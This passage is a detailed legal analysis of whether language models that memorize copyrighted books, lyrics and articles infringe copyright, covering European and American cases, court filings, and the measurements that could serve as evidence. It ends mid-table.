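*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, but the court may not decide whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two of them about training.

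Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. He wants the court to reject both training questions as inadmissible, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He sees no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He also thinks training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publisher's right covers. On the other two questions, he advises that a chatbot can in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it fetches articles from the web and reuses them in its answers.

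Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, does discuss training and the trained model in case the judges want to address them, and he thinks that training on works involves reproducing them. But he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. His advice doesn't bind the court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow him, OpenAI's appeal in Munich may be a better route to a European ruling on memorization, since the German judges could refer the question themselves.

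### What follows if a model is a copy

Calling a model a copy doesn't make it unlawful in the United States, because the developer can still plead fair use. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments that training is fair use would also apply to memorized text that never reaches users. But if the fair use defense fails, the developer is liable for the model itself, and every duplicate of the model is another infringing copy.

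Treating a model as a copy of the works it memorized creates a bigger problem for open-weight models. OpenAI keeps copies of its models on servers it controls. Meta lets anyone download Llama, and a company that puts Llama on its own server makes a new copy of whatever books the model contains. Both Meta and the company could be liable, even if neither ever prompts the model to output text from *Harry Potter*.

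Lemley and Cooper think it makes little sense to expose open models to greater damages merely because of how developers distribute them. But people who download a model can run it without filters, which is a reason to treat open models differently.

American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. In its suit, the *New York Times* has asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for a judge to refuse. A memorized novel takes up only a tiny part of a large model, and destroying the model would destroy everything else it can do. An order against Meta also wouldn't delete the copies that other people have already downloaded.

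Removing only the infringing text would be a milder remedy, but nobody has a reliable way to do this. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a text can leave traces of it and damage unrelated abilities. Licensing the memorized works would require identifying them, and Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of time on GPUs, the chips that run these models, to test about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3.

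The Munich court recognized that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might comply by combining output filters, licenses and retraining. A filter could stop the chatbot from reciting the lyrics, but it wouldn't remove the reproduction that the court found in the model. To address that reproduction, OpenAI would need a license or a model that hasn't memorized the lyrics.

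## What have American courts decided about memorization and fair use?

No American court appears to have rejected a fair use defense because a model had memorized a work. In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California held that training on books was fair use. One assumed that the models had memorized the books, and the other had evidence that the models could reproduce very little of them. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected the defense for a legal search engine that showed users only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy.

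### Bartz v. Anthropic: a judge assumes memorization

Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated books, bought and scanned millions more, and trained its Claude models on selections from both. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California considered the copies Anthropic made for training separately from those it kept in a permanent library.

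Alsup described four kinds of training copy. Engineers made the first three by copying each chosen book from the library, removing clutter such as page numbers, and converting the cleaned text into tokens. The fourth was inside the trained model. The authors contended that each model kept "compressed" copies of the works it had trained on, and Alsup assumed this was true. On that assumption, the models had memorized the books almost verbatim and could have reproduced them on request.

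He did not find that this was true. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. The judge must resolve any doubts about the facts in favor of the other side, here the authors. Their evidence included an expert's report and a document describing how the models memorize "A LOT, like A LOT".

Alsup's assumption goes well beyond what researchers have measured. In the books study by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had coverage under 2 percent for 126 of 200 books. An author who proved that a Claude model had memorized most of one novel would therefore prove less than Alsup already assumed.

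Even so, Alsup called training "transformative — spectacularly so". He wrote that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies served a transformative use too. Anthropic therefore won without having to show that its models held only statistics.

Authors still have some room to argue over the word "reasonably." The authors suing Anthropic argued that it could have trained its models without their books. Alsup answered that a model needs billions of words, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using the next. His answer explains why a developer might train on a novel, but not why the finished model needs to be able to recite it. Since deduplication and the goldfish loss can reduce memorization, another author could argue that a model retained more text than its training required.

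The plaintiffs also argued that Anthropic intended its models to memorize the creative elements of their books. Alsup compared this to a person who memorizes the modern classics and then writes in a blend of their styles, which copyright allows. The comparison works well for style, which copyright does not protect, but less well for memorized sentences, because a model might legally be a copy, while a reader's memory is not treated as one.

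### The absence of infringing outputs

Alsup gave much more weight to what users received. Anthropic had placed filtering software between its models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy of their books. He relied on this under three of the four fair use factors:

- On the purpose of the use, he compared Anthropic's filters to the limits Google placed on snippets.
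- On the amount taken, he looked mainly at how much text became available to the public, which was none, instead of how much Anthropic had copied.
- On market harm, he reasoned that readers could not use Claude's output as a substitute copy of the books.

Alsup wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had received infringing text, and he left them free to bring it without saying who would win. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* adds that the authors did not challenge the text the models produced before filtering, so the ruling does not address it. Alsup's reasoning is also less helpful to the maker of an open-weight model.

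Less than two months after the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues began tests that extracted almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their results cast doubt on Alsup's general statement that Anthropic's software ensured that no infringing output ever reached users. They do not contradict the record in Bartz, because the researchers bypassed safeguards and did not test the plaintiffs' books. J. K. Rowling could present evidence that the Bartz plaintiffs did not have, though a judge might discount it if ordinary users would never take the same steps.

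### Kadrey v. Meta: both sides test the model

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Chhabria, 2025), a suit by 13 authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Experts for both sides had tested the Llama models for memorization of the authors' books, so Chhabria did not have to assume anything about it.

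Meta had given the models extra training to stop them from outputting memorized text. Meta's expert then used prompts designed to bring out such text, but could not get any model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. In 60 percent of her tests, the plaintiffs' expert got the model most prone to regurgitation to produce 50 tokens. But she testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

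Chhabria sometimes calls this limit "50 words", although 50 tokens are usually fewer than 50 words. The 60 percent is a success rate and does not show how much of any book was reproduced. A tester who succeeded with six of ten passages would report the same rate as one who succeeded with 3,000 of 5,000. Fifty tokens is the standard suffix length, and Chhabria does not say whether the plaintiffs' expert tried to get longer passages.

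Chhabria concluded from these tests that nobody could use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books. This mattered most for market harm. He reasoned that if Llama could generate significant portions of a book, people would read those instead of buying the book. He noted that Google's snippets had been lawful even though they could reveal a larger share of a book, but acknowledged that the snippets were scattered and that even a short passage can matter.

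The same evidence defeated the authors' argument that Llama repackaged their books. It also made the amount Meta had copied less important, since copying only half of a novel would not have made Llama any less of a substitute for it.

### Does the books study contradict the Kadrey record?

The finding that Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* does not contradict the experts' findings about the plaintiffs' books, because Rowling was not a plaintiff. The same model can reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey.

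The result for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* comes closer to a conflict, because coverage was 14.3 percent, which a court might well call a significant percentage. But coverage adds up separate passages, so a model could reach 14.3 percent without producing more than 50 tokens at a time.

An author in a similar case could present both the length of the longest passage and the share of the book the model memorized, and the share might look much worse for the developer.

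### Chhabria rejects the non-expressive argument

Meta also argued that it had copied the books only to reach their "functional elements". It relied on Sega v. Accolade and on Sony v. Connectix, a similar decision from 2000 about Sony's game console. It cited the Google Books case to show that it had extracted non-expressive information.

Chhabria disagreed. Meta itself said that its models learn from word order, word choice, grammar and syntax. Because people express ideas through these, he reasoned, the statistical relationships in a model are "the product of creative expression". He added that Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, but Llama needs good writing to learn from.

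This reply addresses the purpose claim and does not depend on memorization, since it applies even if Meta wanted only general patterns from the books. But a pattern can come from expression without being protected expression. Novelists' word choices explain why "upon" often follows "once", yet no novelist owns that fact. Chhabria himself held that Llama could lawfully imitate an author's style. His argument shows that training depends on expression, but it does not show that the trained model contains protected expression.

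Chhabria's point also did not change the outcome. He made it under the second factor, the nature of the work, which he said rarely matters much. He still found that training was highly transformative, because people use Llama to edit emails, translate and write code, whereas they read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education. He suggested that a model designed to produce close copies of its training data would have a weaker claim, though training it would probably still be somewhat transformative.

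Alsup had also accepted that Anthropic chose books for their expressive qualities, including what one document called "good writing". Neither judge had to consider training non-expressive to find it fair.

### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the authors had overlooked their best argument, which he called market dilution. A model can harm the market for a book by helping people produce a flood of competing books, even if none of them copies a sentence from it. For example, a reader might buy an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one.

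He expected the harm to vary. AI-generated mysteries would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed more vulnerable than most novels. He also thought courts should compare the effects of a model trained on copyrighted books with the effects of one trained without them, since the second might also produce competing books.

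Alsup had rejected a similar argument two days earlier. He wrote that authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books. Chhabria called this analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model can generate countless works with very little time or creativity. He also disagreed with Matthew Sag, who had argued that only infringing outputs should count as market harm.

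Kadrey and the other authors barely raised the issue, and left it out of their complaint and their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. The authors briefly discussed AI-generated books on Amazon, but offered no evidence that Llama could write such books or that readers bought them instead of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but said that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The decision binds only the 13 authors. The law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes it as a roadmap for others.

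A writer of gardening guides could win on market dilution without showing that the model can reproduce a single sentence of the guides, so even a filter that blocked all memorized text would not protect the developer from that claim. Writers with the best evidence of memorization may have weak dilution claims, because a reader who wants *Harry Potter* is unlikely to settle for an AI-written story about another wizard.

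The two judges agreed on more than their disagreement about dilution suggests:

| Question | Alsup | Chhabria |
|---|---|---|
| How much had the models memorized? | Nearly all of the books, by assumption | Experts got no more than 50 tokens at a time |
| Was training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for licensing books as training data count as harm? | No | No |
| Does competition from non-infringing AI text count as harm? | No | Yes, if the authors prove it |
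| Was it fair use to download pirated books? | Not for a permanent library | Yes, for training, on the evidence in this case |

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: losing without regurgitation

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes a competing AI search engine built by Ross, a startup. Users asked legal questions in plain language, and the software answered with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright.

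To train the software, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The software learned from the memos which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.

Ross's software did not generate text, so testing it for regurgitated headnotes would have been pointless. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* records that the question on appeal described a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs". The evidence of copying came from the training memos. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the matching memo question and the court opinion. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that he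 thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Comparing the questions with the opinions let him rule out that the memo writers had taken the words directly from a judge.

Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025, and the Third Circuit affirmed his decision on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool.

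A developer can therefore lose on fair use even if its product never shows users any protected expression. Ross also had a version of the purpose claim, since it wanted to learn how questions relate to answers. It lost mainly because it used Thomson Reuters's work to build a substitute for that company's product.

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticized Judge Bibas for not explaining why Ross's copying differed from that of Turnitin, HathiTrust and Google Books. One possible explanation is competition, since lawyers could use Ross in place of Westlaw, while Turnitin doesn't replace the student essays it copies.

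### Does Ross apply to chatbots?

According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit specified that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, has already published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

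Alsup had distinguished Bibas's earlier decision because Ross built a tool for finding court opinions to compete with another such tool. He thought a better comparison for Claude would be an AI tool that learned from legal documents and then wrote new ones. That distinction gives a chatbot's developer a stronger defense against a novelist's lawsuit than against a newspaper's, because a reader who asks a chatbot about the day's events may want much the same thing as someone opening a news site.

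Whether copyright protects the headnotes remains disputed. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If the headnotes had no protection, Ross would not have needed a fair use defense.

### OpenAI and the music publishers

The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing roughly a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft together. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), the companies say the models learn from works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products. On November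 6, Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organizations outside the case. He had not ruled on the parties' requests by November 11.

Stein has evidence about outputs that neither California judge had. The plaintiffs say the models reproduce their work for users, whereas OpenAI says its expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million conversations. If Stein followed Alsup, he would have to decide whether this evidence makes the lawsuit the "different case" that Alsup mentioned. If he followed Chhabria, evidence of lost sales and readers could matter more than the 24 reproductions.

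Neither approach binds him, nor does the Third Circuit's ruling in Ross, but he must follow the Second Circuit's decisions on Google Books and HathiTrust. He might also decide that the case needs a trial. If the dispute over how often ChatGPT reproduces articles could change the result, a jury would have to settle the facts first.

A case about song lyrics would be harder for a developer to defend, because memorization of lyrics is easier to prove. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, which Chhabria cites, music publishers asked a California court for a preliminary injunction that would cover the training of future models. The court's March 2025 ruling addressed that request and was not a final judgment on fair use. No American court appears to have issued a counterpart to the Munich judgment on memorized lyrics yet.

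## Does memorizing some works make the training expressive?

A developer can train a model to learn the general patterns of English and still end up with one that reproduces *1984*. That model contains some of Orwell's expression, which contradicts the content claim. But the purpose claim is about why the developer copied the book, and memorization that is only a side effect may be weak evidence of that reason. The people who have written to Judge Stein about the OpenAI cases disagree over whether the side effect matters. Some critics argue that training is expressive even if the model memorizes nothing.

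### Memorization as a by-product

Developers say they would rather avoid memorization. Meta, for example, said in comments quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, that the purpose of training is to identify language patterns across a broad body of text, not to extract or reproduce protected expression. A company trains a chatbot to answer new questions and write new text, and it earns very little when the chatbot recites a novel that costs a few dollars in a shop.

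The plaintiffs in the Bartz case compared training to compression, such as shrinking a large file into a ZIP file. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag replies that this comparison wrongly suggests models treat every work the same way. MP3 software discards the same kinds of information from every song, following rules its designers chose in advance. Memorization is uneven, and nobody can predict exactly which works a model will retain word for word. A company that wanted to store books would be unlikely to choose a method that keeps *Harry Potter* but loses *Sandman Slim*.

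The by-product argument describes the developer's aim better than it describes the algorithm. Training adjusts the weights to make the exact next token of each passage more probable, and memorizing the passage is one way to do that. The same adjustments also produce the general patterns. So a developer can say that it did not want memorization, but not that memorization is unrelated to the training method.

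In his October 2026 brief, Sag argues that courts should measure transformativeness by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he accepts that even a tiny percentage of memorized text, such as 0.001 percent of trillions of tokens, can be a lot of text. For the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, that would be 150 million tokens, or about 1,500 novels the length of the first *Harry Potter* book. But he calls this mostly irrelevant to fair use, which he says depends on whether models ordinarily reproduce protected expression. In 2023 he had warned that more than a trivial amount of memorization would jeopardize the fair use defense, so he now seems less worried about text that a model memorizes but doesn't output.

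Sag's test favors OpenAI if the company's count of 24 reproductions in 20 million conversations is roughly right. However, the result depends on which conditions count as realistic. Sag contrasts ordinary use with "extensive adversarial prompting". That phrase describes the extraction of books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well, but it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well because the researchers only had to keep asking for more.

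### Can courts separate training from outputs?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation on September 1, goes further than Sag. The government states its policy interest openly, arguing that a licensing requirement would hamper American companies and threaten national security. Its legal argument is that collecting works, training on them and generating answers are separate uses that a judge must assess individually.

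It relies for this on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court considered only whether the license was fair use, not whether Warhol's making of the portrait decades earlier was.

The U.S. Department of Justice argues that training by itself reveals nothing to the public, so ChatGPT's later outputs should not affect whether the training was transformative. If that is right, no amount of memorization could make training expressive. Authors could still sue over particular outputs, but the department adds that a "tiny sliver" of anomalous reproductions would not justify a remedy against training.

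In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag agrees with most of the filing but finds this part too categorical. He imagines a model that is trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels and reliably produces stories that closely reproduce Rowling's characters, plots and expression. He thinks it would be artificial to say that these stories reveal nothing about the copying behind the model. He doubts that anyone could defend a model's training as transformative if, in ordinary operation, the model produced infringing text in very large volumes and a large percentage of the time. He adds that this concession poses little risk to real developers, because a model that reliably reconstructed its training data would be an extremely expensive way to copy it.

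The U.S. Copyright Office draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Warhol decision. It agrees that courts need to consider different uses separately, but says that training is rarely a developer's ultimate goal, so courts must also look at what the developer does with the model. It cites the Google Books case, in which the Second Circuit considered the search tool and the snippets as well as the scanning.

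On this point the Copyright Office has the stronger argument, because the developers' own defense also relies on the outputs. Training seems transformative largely because the finished model can translate, write code and edit emails, and the government quotes Judge Chhabria's list of such tasks. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article that defends the developers, argues that letting people generate new, non-infringing works makes the training more transformative. A judge who counts the useful outputs in favor of training would need a reason to ignore the infringing ones completely, though they might still count for very little if they are rare.

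### Learning from expression without memorizing it

The Copyright Office says that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", since a model that corrects grammar or translates emails has little in common with a copy of *The Big Sleep*. But it rejects the argument that training is non-expressive and therefore inherently transformative.

The Office reasons that a language model learns more than the meanings of words. Developers train models on examples that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the models learn how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which the Office calls "the essence of linguistic expression". Similarly, the Office says a developer that only wanted to show a model what the world looks like could use images from security cameras and street-mapping cars, yet developers often choose attractive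 stock photographs.

Authors and publishers had raised the same objection in their comments to the Office. The Authors Guild said that AI companies seek out books for their expressive content, including story structure and character development. The Association of American Publishers said that training extracts only the author's expressive choices, meaning the words and their order.

Like Judge Chhabria's reply to Meta, this objection does not depend on memorization. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 thrillers and uses deduplication and other methods to prevent it from reproducing a single sentence of any of them. The model can still write a chapter that ends on a cliffhanger, because it has learned from thousands of authors' choices how such chapters go. Extraction tests would find no memorized text, but the Copyright Office could still make the same argument. So an author who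 relies on this objection gains little from proving that the model has memorized *1984*.

The Office mentions memorization when it states its conclusion, but only as one of two sufficient conditions. It says that nobody can fairly call training non-expressive if the model either generates expressive content (as nearly every chatbot does) or potentially reproduces copyrighted expression.

In his brief, Sag dismisses as "vague assertions" the claims that models approximate or absorb expressive value. In earlier comments to the Copyright Office, he and the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman argued that a model derives abstractions and associations that copyright does not protect. For example, a model might learn from *The Big Sleep* that detective novels often open with a visit to a client.

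Part of this disagreement is about the word "expressive". Sag calls a use expressive if it communicates the original expression to an audience. The Copyright Office calls training expressive because of what the model learns from and what it later produces. Training on the 10,000 thrillers would be non-expressive in Sag's sense and expressive in the Office's. The law doesn't clearly support either usage. The Motion Picture Association told the Office that courts have never recognized a doctrine of "non-expressive use" and ask only whether a use is transformative, as one part of the fair use analysis.

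The Office also rejects the comparison with human learning, because a student can't copy every book in the library to educate herself and call it fair use. The law professor Benjamin Sobel similarly argued in 2017 that a person who copies works can't defeat an infringement claim merely by showing that he learned from them. Robert Brauneis, another law professor, argues that copyright's exclusive rights are based on human limits that generative training exceeds. People remember books imperfectly and write slowly, while a developer can make perfect copies of millions of books and produce a model that writes very quickly.

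The Justice Department prefers the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed Hemingway money for everything she later wrote. The example is a good answer to the claim that learning from expression taints whatever comes afterward, but it doesn't address Brauneis's argument about scale.

In its October 2026 brief, the Copyright Alliance denies that training serves any transformative purpose. It argues that the Warhol decision significantly undermined the older fair use cases that OpenAI relies on, and that those cases are distinguishable anyway. It also argues that a transformative purpose would not settle the matter, because licensing markets for training data exist and developers harm those markets when they copy without paying. A plaintiff could make each of these arguments about a model that had memorized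 nothing.

The two federal agencies therefore take different sides, and neither's view binds Judge Stein. Price (2025) noted in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Prepublication Version of Report* that the Office had released only a pre-publication version but expected no substantive changes to the analysis or conclusions. The Justice Department has told Stein that he owes no deference to the Office's view of market dilution.

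### Does a foreseeable side effect count?

OpenAI has called regurgitation a "rare bug", and Anthropic has called it unintended. *The rare bug is an existential threat*, a 2025 post on an AI and copyright blog, objects that the bug has persisted through several rounds of further training and safeguards. Researchers had shown by 2021 that repeated text leads to memorization, so a developer that trains a large model on web data today can expect some memorization.

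Sag's point that nobody can predict which works a model will memorize is only a partial answer. A developer can know that its model will memorize some works without knowing which ones. It can also reasonably guess that very widely quoted books will be among them, and it can test the finished model for memorization before releasing it.

Still, a person can foresee a result without aiming at it, as someone who mows a lawn foresees the noise. But the first fair use factor covers the "purpose and character" of a use, and a judge could treat a foreseeable side effect as part of the use's character even if it wasn't part of the purpose. The Google Books decision supports something like this, because the judges considered how well Google had guarded its scans against theft, a result Google plainly didn't want.

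On that approach, a developer's precautions matter more than its intentions. Sag (2026) argues in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* that companies can preserve their fair use defense by monitoring and filtering outputs, and compares this to Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The Copyright Office likewise says that training may be more transformative when a developer effectively prevents the model from supplying excerpts of copyrighted works. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to an order requiring it to maintain such safeguards.

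If filters count in judging training, a filter installed in June could oddly improve the legal character of copying done in January. This makes sense if the purpose of training includes the product the developer means to offer, as the Copyright Office thinks. The government wants courts to assess training alone, and on that view the filter should make no difference to the training claim.

Some training choices also make memorization look less accidental. The Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia, contains multiple copies of documents from many of its sources, including Books3. If a developer repeats novels because it values the writing, it has accepted a higher risk that the model will memorize them. That would be better evidence of an expressive purpose than memorization caused by stray quotations on the web. But repetition doesn't guarantee memorization, since Cooper and colleagues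 could extract little of any book from Pythia 12B.

### One book or the whole collection?

Developers usually describe their purpose in terms of the whole collection, but an author sues over her own book. Sag writes that any single piece of data typically has a microscopic influence on a model, and Meta told the Copyright Office that it needs massive amounts of content that it can't reasonably license one work at a time.

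The Association of American Publishers argues that training collections are so large that no individual book is necessary to train a language model. Under the Warhol decision, copying is easier to justify when it is reasonably necessary to the new purpose. But the same reasoning would exclude every book in turn, and a developer needs a great many. The publishers' better argument is that developers could pay for the books. The Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets already exist. Sag replies that these markets cover access to valuable collections, and that clearing rights across the whole internet is impossible because finding and paying most of the owners would cost more than their permission is worth.

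The statute's fair use factors differ in scope. The first concerns the purpose and character of "the use", which could be the training of a model on millions of works. The third concerns how much was taken relative to "the copyrighted work as a whole", and the fourth concerns the market for that work. A judge can therefore accept one general purpose for the entire collection and still reach different results for different books.

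As far as anyone has shown, Meta copied *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* for the same reason. Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of the first, but that is poor evidence that Meta had an expressive purpose for only that book. The difference in memorization could still matter a lot to the third and fourth fair use factors, especially if people can extract the text from the model.

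Developers may also find it hard to rely on average memorization rates when they defend themselves against claims of market dilution. Sag objects to the market dilution theory because it relies on collective harm, whereas copyright gives individual rights in particular works. If harm has to be shown for a particular work, Rowling should be able to rely on how much of her book a model has memorized, even if the average for other books is low.

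A developer that trains a model further on a small set of works has a weaker claim to a general purpose. The Copyright Office gives the example of an image model further trained on pictures from a popular animated series to generate its characters. The Office finds it hard to see that use as transformative unless the use comments on or parodies the series. In such a case, a judge could infer the purpose from the choice of works and the product, without any test for memorization.

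### Text that is stored but never shown

After the Google Books decision, an author can't defeat fair use merely by proving that a defendant stores her text. The Justice Department relies on the Second Circuit's statement that what matters is how much of a work becomes accessible to the public. Sag similarly sees little legal significance in text that a model may have memorized but doesn't reveal.

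The Copyright Office accepts that memorized text in a model's weights is probably a copy, but says that how often a model memorizes text and whether people can access that text may affect fair use. A developer could therefore win on fair use even if its model contains several novels.

Developers face a difficulty because, unlike Google, they mostly don't need the text they have stored. A chatbot may need to reproduce some text exactly, since people ask for famous quotations, but it can translate an email without being able to reproduce chapter nine of *The Hobbit*. The Warhol decision came eight years after Google Books and puts more emphasis on justification, so an author could ask what justifies keeping the chapter.

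A developer could argue that nobody can reliably remove memorized text from a finished model. That argument is less convincing for the next model, because the developer can deduplicate the training data first. Even so, memorized text that a production model's safeguards keep from users is probably one of the weaker grounds for attacking fair use, though it becomes a stronger one if the safeguards often fail.

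### Releasing the weights

Meta's publishing a model's weights does not change why it copied the books, but it lets people run the model without Meta's filters. According to the Copyright Office, people downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in one month of 2025.

The government's argument doesn't cover publishing the model's weights. The government argues that training reveals nothing to the public, and that courts should assess each use separately. Publishing the weights is a separate act from training, so under that approach it needs its own justification. People who download the model could face legal claims too. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a judge refused to dismiss artists' claims against a company that had used Stable Diffusion but had not helped to train it.

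Free release has one advantage for the developer under the first fair use factor, which favors noncommercial uses. The Copyright Office says that when a company gives model weights away for others to study or build on, any link to its own profits may be too weak to make the use commercial. This would not help a company that also uses the model in its paid products or charges its largest users for a license.

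Sag's test is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because the developer has no conversation logs showing how people use it. Most people who download Llama presumably want to build software with it. But Cooper and colleagues needed only about 100 lines of code to extract *Harry Potter*, and anyone who published such a program would make extraction easy for everyone else.

### Which of these disputes can evidence settle?

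Most of the arguments combine a legal question with a factual one. The exception is the objection about word choice and arrangement, where both sides broadly agree on how models learn but disagree about what to call it.

| Dispute | Legal question | Facts that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Training and outputs | Can outputs affect the judgment on training? | How often ordinary users receive protected text |
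| Word choice and arrangement | Is it expressive to learn from expression without communicating it? | Almost none about memorization |
| Foreseeable side effects | Does the "character" of a use include unwanted results? | What the developer knew, and what prevention would have cost |
| One book or the collection | Which unit applies to each factor? | How much of the plaintiff's book the model memorized |
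| Stored text | Does the developer have to justify keeping it? | How well the safeguards work, and whether the model needs the text |
| Open weights | Is publication a separate use? | How easily people can extract the book |

Judge Stein's answer to the first legal question could make much of the evidence irrelevant to the training claim. If he adopts the government's strict separation, even proof of thousands of reproductions would not affect his view of why OpenAI copied the publishers' articles. If he takes Sag's approach, the dispute over the 20 million conversations becomes central, and the numbers so far favor OpenAI.

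## Which measurements could serve as evidence in court?

A copyright suit over a language model can raise several legal questions, and a measurement that is strong evidence on one may be nearly useless on another. Coverage of 90 percent is good evidence that a model contains most of a novel, but it doesn't show that readers could use the model in place of the paperback. Cooper warns that evidence of memorization isn't automatically evidence of market substitution. The table lists a suggested measurement for each question.

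| Legal question | Most useful measurement | Access needed | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the book for training? | Training records or, failing those, extraction of long passages found nowhere else | The developer's files, or text output | With extraction alone, whether the developer had the whole book |
| Does the model contain the book? | Coverage, with a negative control | Token probabilities | Whether the law treats the model as a copy |
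| Are outputs substantially similar to the book? | Side-by-side comparison | Text output | How often users receive such outputs |
| Could outputs replace the book? | Near-verbatim recall from a short prompt, with the cost | Text output | Whether readers really use the model this way |
| Can authors sue together? | Coverage of a random sample of their books | Token probabilities | Which of the untested books the model memorized |
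| What remedy fits? | Number of memorized works, and tests before and after a fix | Token probabilities and the finished product | How much money the owners lost |

An author often doesn't need a memorization test to prove that a developer copied her book for training. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants concede these copies and defend them as fair use. If a developer denies using a particular book, its records are better evidence than any test of the model, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

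No score can replace the comparison that judges and juries make when they decide whether two works are substantially similar. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* explains that the best measurement depends on the work. Works that consist mostly of facts or conventional elements, such as many news articles, get "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying, so a count of matching words suits them well. A novel with well-developed characters gets "thick" protection, so a chatbot might infringe by retelling the story in new words, which a test for verbatim text would miss. The paper cites a 2024 benchmark, CopyBench, as evidence that models can reproduce a book's characters and their relationships without reusing its wording.

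To show that outputs could replace a book, an expert should start from a short prompt and report how much of the book the model reproduces in order, how much other text it adds, and what the attempt costs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a nearly complete *Harry Potter* with little other text, but the attempt cost $120. A claim of market dilution needs different evidence, such as sales figures.

### Why the scientific threshold need not be the legal one

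Cooper and colleagues chose the 0.1 percent threshold in the books study to avoid mistaking chance for memorization, and they say copyright law may need a different threshold. The table shows how coverage changes with the threshold.

| Model and book | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
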